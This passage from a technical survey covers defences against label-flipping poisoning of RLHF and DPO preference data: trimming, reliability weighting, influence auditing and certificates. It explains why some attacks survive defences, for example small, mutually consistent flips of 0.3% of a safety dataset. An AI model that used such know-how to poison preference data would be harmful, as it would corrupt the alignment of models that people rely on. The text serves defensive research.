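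Trimming helped much less against the greedy targeted attack of Yang and colleagues. Adding it to DPO with a penalty towards the reference policy lowered the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118. In tests on three datasets, trimming with a penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20–30% of the labels, but at smaller rates the defence's own bias could do more harm than the attack. Most of the successful attacks described earlier altered 5% of the comparisons or fewer.

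Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, discard the records that fit the reward model worst. They assume an attacker can alter a share $\varepsilon$ of the $N$ records in any way, changing outputs as well as labels. Their estimate maximises the likelihood over both the parameters and the choice of which $(1-\varepsilon)N$ records to keep. After adjusting the features for outliers, the algorithm alternates between selecting the best-fitting records and refitting the parameters.

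Trimming can distort the fit even when the data are clean. If A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, trimming 10% removes ten of B's wins and raises the fitted difference from 0.405 to 0.693. If an attacker has already flipped ten of A's wins, the record is 50–50, and removing ten wins from either item gives an equally good fit.

The guarantee bounds how much true reward the final policy loses compared with a good one. If the clean data cover every feature direction, the bound is almost proportional to $\varepsilon$, the share of bad records. Under two weaker coverage assumptions, it grows like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so halving it requires cutting $\varepsilon$ to a quarter or a sixteenth, respectively.

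The first result is also very restrictive for large models, because it requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most a fifth of a coverage constant. With feature vectors of length at most 1, that constant can't exceed 4 divided by the number of features. For a chatbot reward with 4,096 features, the guarantee therefore covers at most 0.02% bad records. Mandal and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

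### Reliability weights

Luo and colleagues estimate how far to trust each comparison instead of using one flip rate. Their method, RW-DPO, gives comparison $i$ a reliability $a_i$ between 0 and 1 and models the probability of its recorded verdict as

$$a_i\,p_i + (1-a_i)(1-p_i)$$

Setting a comparison's reliability $a_i$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the comparison uninformative, and 0 reverses its label. A penalty on $-\log a_i$ keeps most reliabilities at exactly 1. The penalty stops growing beyond a certain point, so strong enough evidence can reverse a label completely. The algorithm starts from an ordinary DPO fit, lowers the reliability of comparisons whose labels the fit strongly contradicts, retrains and repeats.

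They also prove a limit on any such method. If the true reward difference $d$ is known and a label is equally likely to be correct or flipped, the best possible test on one annotation makes a mistake with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. That is 40% at a difference of 0.405 and 5% at a difference of 3. Identifying every flip among $n$ comparisons requires differences of about $\log n$, or 9.2 for 10,000 comparisons.

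RW-DPO provably finds the detectable flips when the reward is linear, reward differences grow faster than $\log n$, and the first DPO fit already points in nearly the right direction. The last assumption is a problem under targeted attacks, which try to change that direction. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a minority of flips tied to particular features can violate it. The main theorems also require a more cautious setting than any Luo and colleagues used in their experiments.

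In simulations with randomly flipped labels, RW-DPO reduced the average relative error in the parameters from 0.632 to 0.381. The angle between the estimated and true parameters barely changed, from 0.383 to 0.378 radians. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting the size of the rewards, which doesn't affect how they rank outputs. When annotators made errors only on easy pairs, the angle fell more, from 0.150 to 0.092 radians. In that test, the method flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones.

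The language-model test used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored each policy's answers higher than those of a policy trained with DPO on unflipped labels. PLC-DPO is another 2026 method that adjusts each comparison according to the model's current preference.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
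|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, given the true rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| cDPO, given the true rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO held up well even though it flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the other comparisons, so its success probably didn't depend on finding most of the flips. PLC-DPO did equally well, although its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. All the flips in this test were random, so it provides no evidence about an attacker who chooses which pairs to flip.

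### Auditing with influence

Influence scores can help people find comparisons worth checking. Min and colleagues trained reward models on 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. To imitate biased annotators, they first flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one test and 4.17% to favour flattery in another. After training, they flagged the comparisons that most increased the loss on a trusted set without that bias.

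The measure of detection was the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped comparison scores higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Influence reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, against about 0.6 for the other scoring methods. At the same false-alarm rate, influence detected 5.3 percentage points more of the length flips than GPT-4o did, and 14.8 points more of the flattery flips.

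The trusted set can be small, since 50 comparisons were enough, but it has to suit the bias. When the trusted set came from a different dataset, the area fell to 0.62. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker wants would struggle to build a suitable one.

Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original dataset, without planted flips. People checked the 100 comparisons that the length test flagged most strongly and judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied. In a random sample of 100 comparisons, 13 were mislabelled. The scores help reviewers choose which comparisons to check, but automatically deleting the flagged ones would have discarded almost as many correct labels as wrong ones.

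### Older poisoning defences

Wu and colleagues tested four defences designed for classifiers against their label flips:

- Spectral outlier detection removes records with unusual internal features.
- Meta-Sift repeatedly trains models to separate clean records from suspicious ones.
- The loss-outlier method trains a model, removes the records with the highest loss and retrains.
- ALIBI adds random noise to the labels, then uses Bayesian inference to account for the noise.

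Wu and colleagues tested three defences on the safety dataset for LLaMA-7B, and flipping 0.3% of the labels remained almost 100% effective against all of them. The loss-outlier method failed even though they let it remove about 135 records, 1.5 times as many as the attacker had flipped. They could not run a fourth defence, Meta-Sift, because it needed too much computation.

ALIBI worked best elsewhere. On Amazon reviews with 10% of labels flipped, it reduced the success rate of the best promotion attack from 100% to about 60%, and the success rate of the best demotion attack to about 40%. It helped in two of the three robot environments. The spectral and loss-outlier methods mostly had little effect in the robot environments or on the reviews, although the loss-outlier method roughly matched ALIBI on Atari games.

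Removing high-loss records fails, probably because the planted labels have small residuals and losses once the model has learned them. The model can learn them because the attacker flips many comparisons of similar outputs, so the labels agree with each other. Influence scores also depend on the residual, so an audit after long training could miss the same flips.

### Certificates against adaptive attackers

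A certificate is a proven upper limit on the damage from any attack of a given kind. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) consider models that keep learning from new records. Each record has probability $\varepsilon$ of coming from an attacker, who sees the model's current parameters before choosing the record.

Let $w'$ be the parameters after one update from $w$, and let $C(w)$ be the damage at $w$. For any function $V$ of the parameters, the long-run average damage is at most

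$$\max_{w,\,z}\left(\mathbb{E}[V(w')] + C(w) - V(w)\right)$$

Once the distribution of the parameters has settled, the average of $V$ is the same before and after an update, so the two $V$ terms cancel on average. This leaves the average damage, which can't exceed the maximum. Every choice of $V$ gives a valid limit, and Bose and colleagues search among quadratic functions for a good $V$.

One experiment used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score individual answers for qualities such as helpfulness. The reward was a weighted sum of fixed features from BERT, a small language model. Poor choices of learning rate and penalty gave higher certificates and made the model more vulnerable to the attacks tested.

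The experiment multiplied each answer's features by its score to get $z$ and minimised the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - w \cdot z)$. It didn't use pairwise comparisons or the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The gradient of the hinge loss stays at full size until $w \cdot z$ reaches 1 and then drops to zero, whereas a logistic residual shrinks gradually. The general inequality also covers Bradley-Terry updates, but someone would still have to compute the maximum for them.

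### Minority preferences

The main objection to removing suspicious comparisons, by hand or by algorithm, is that a rare honest preference can look exactly like an attack. Suppose A beats B in 90 of 100 comparisons. Perhaps 10% of people prefer B, or perhaps everyone prefers A and an attacker flipped ten labels. The data are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

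Defences based on verdicts tend to treat minority preferences as errors. Trimming the worst-fitting 10% of comparisons deletes all ten wins for B and leaves no finite estimate. rDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ also gives no finite estimate. In influence auditing, whoever builds the trusted set decides which preferences are suspect. If that set favours concise answers, the audit may flag people who really do prefer long ones.

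Trim-K and caps on annotators don't depend on which answer won, so they don't single out unpopular verdicts. Trim-K can still delete much of the data on topics where answers differ most.

Many verdicts that go against the majority preference are honest, even when the flip rate is known. If annotators randomly reverse 10% of labels and people prefer A to B 90% of the time, half of the recorded verdicts for B are honest. If people prefer A 99% of the time, only about 8% are. Deleting surprising verdicts is therefore reasonable only where almost all honest verdicts agree.

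Each guarantee settles the question by assuming something about the bad data that the comparisons alone can't confirm.

| Method | Assumption about bad data | Other main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO | Flips are random, at a known rate below 50% | The Bradley-Terry model holds |
| Trim-K | At most $K$ flips, chosen in any way | Log-linear policy and bounded training |
| Trimmed likelihood | At most a known share of records, altered in any way | Clean data cover the relevant features |
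| RW-DPO | A fixed share of flips that doesn't mislead the first fit | Linear reward and large reward differences |
| Adaptive certificate | Each new record is bad with a fixed probability | Bounded features and a computable maximum |

R3M, a 2024 method, estimates a separate error for each comparison. Luo and colleagues note that the theory behind it assumes the share of bad comparisons shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. An attacker who controls a fixed fraction of the annotators violates that assumption.

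Trim-K's guarantee fails if $K$ is too low, but setting it too high discards more honest data, so a generous limit isn't a safe choice when the right value is uncertain.

Information from outside the comparisons can sometimes distinguish a real minority view from an attack. Ten votes for response B from long-standing annotators with varied opinions suggest a real minority, while ten from new accounts that always favour the same company suggest an attack. A developer can also ask new people about the same pair. But if an attacker plants votes that a real minority would also cast, only a limit on each person's contribution keeps that view from counting for more than its share.
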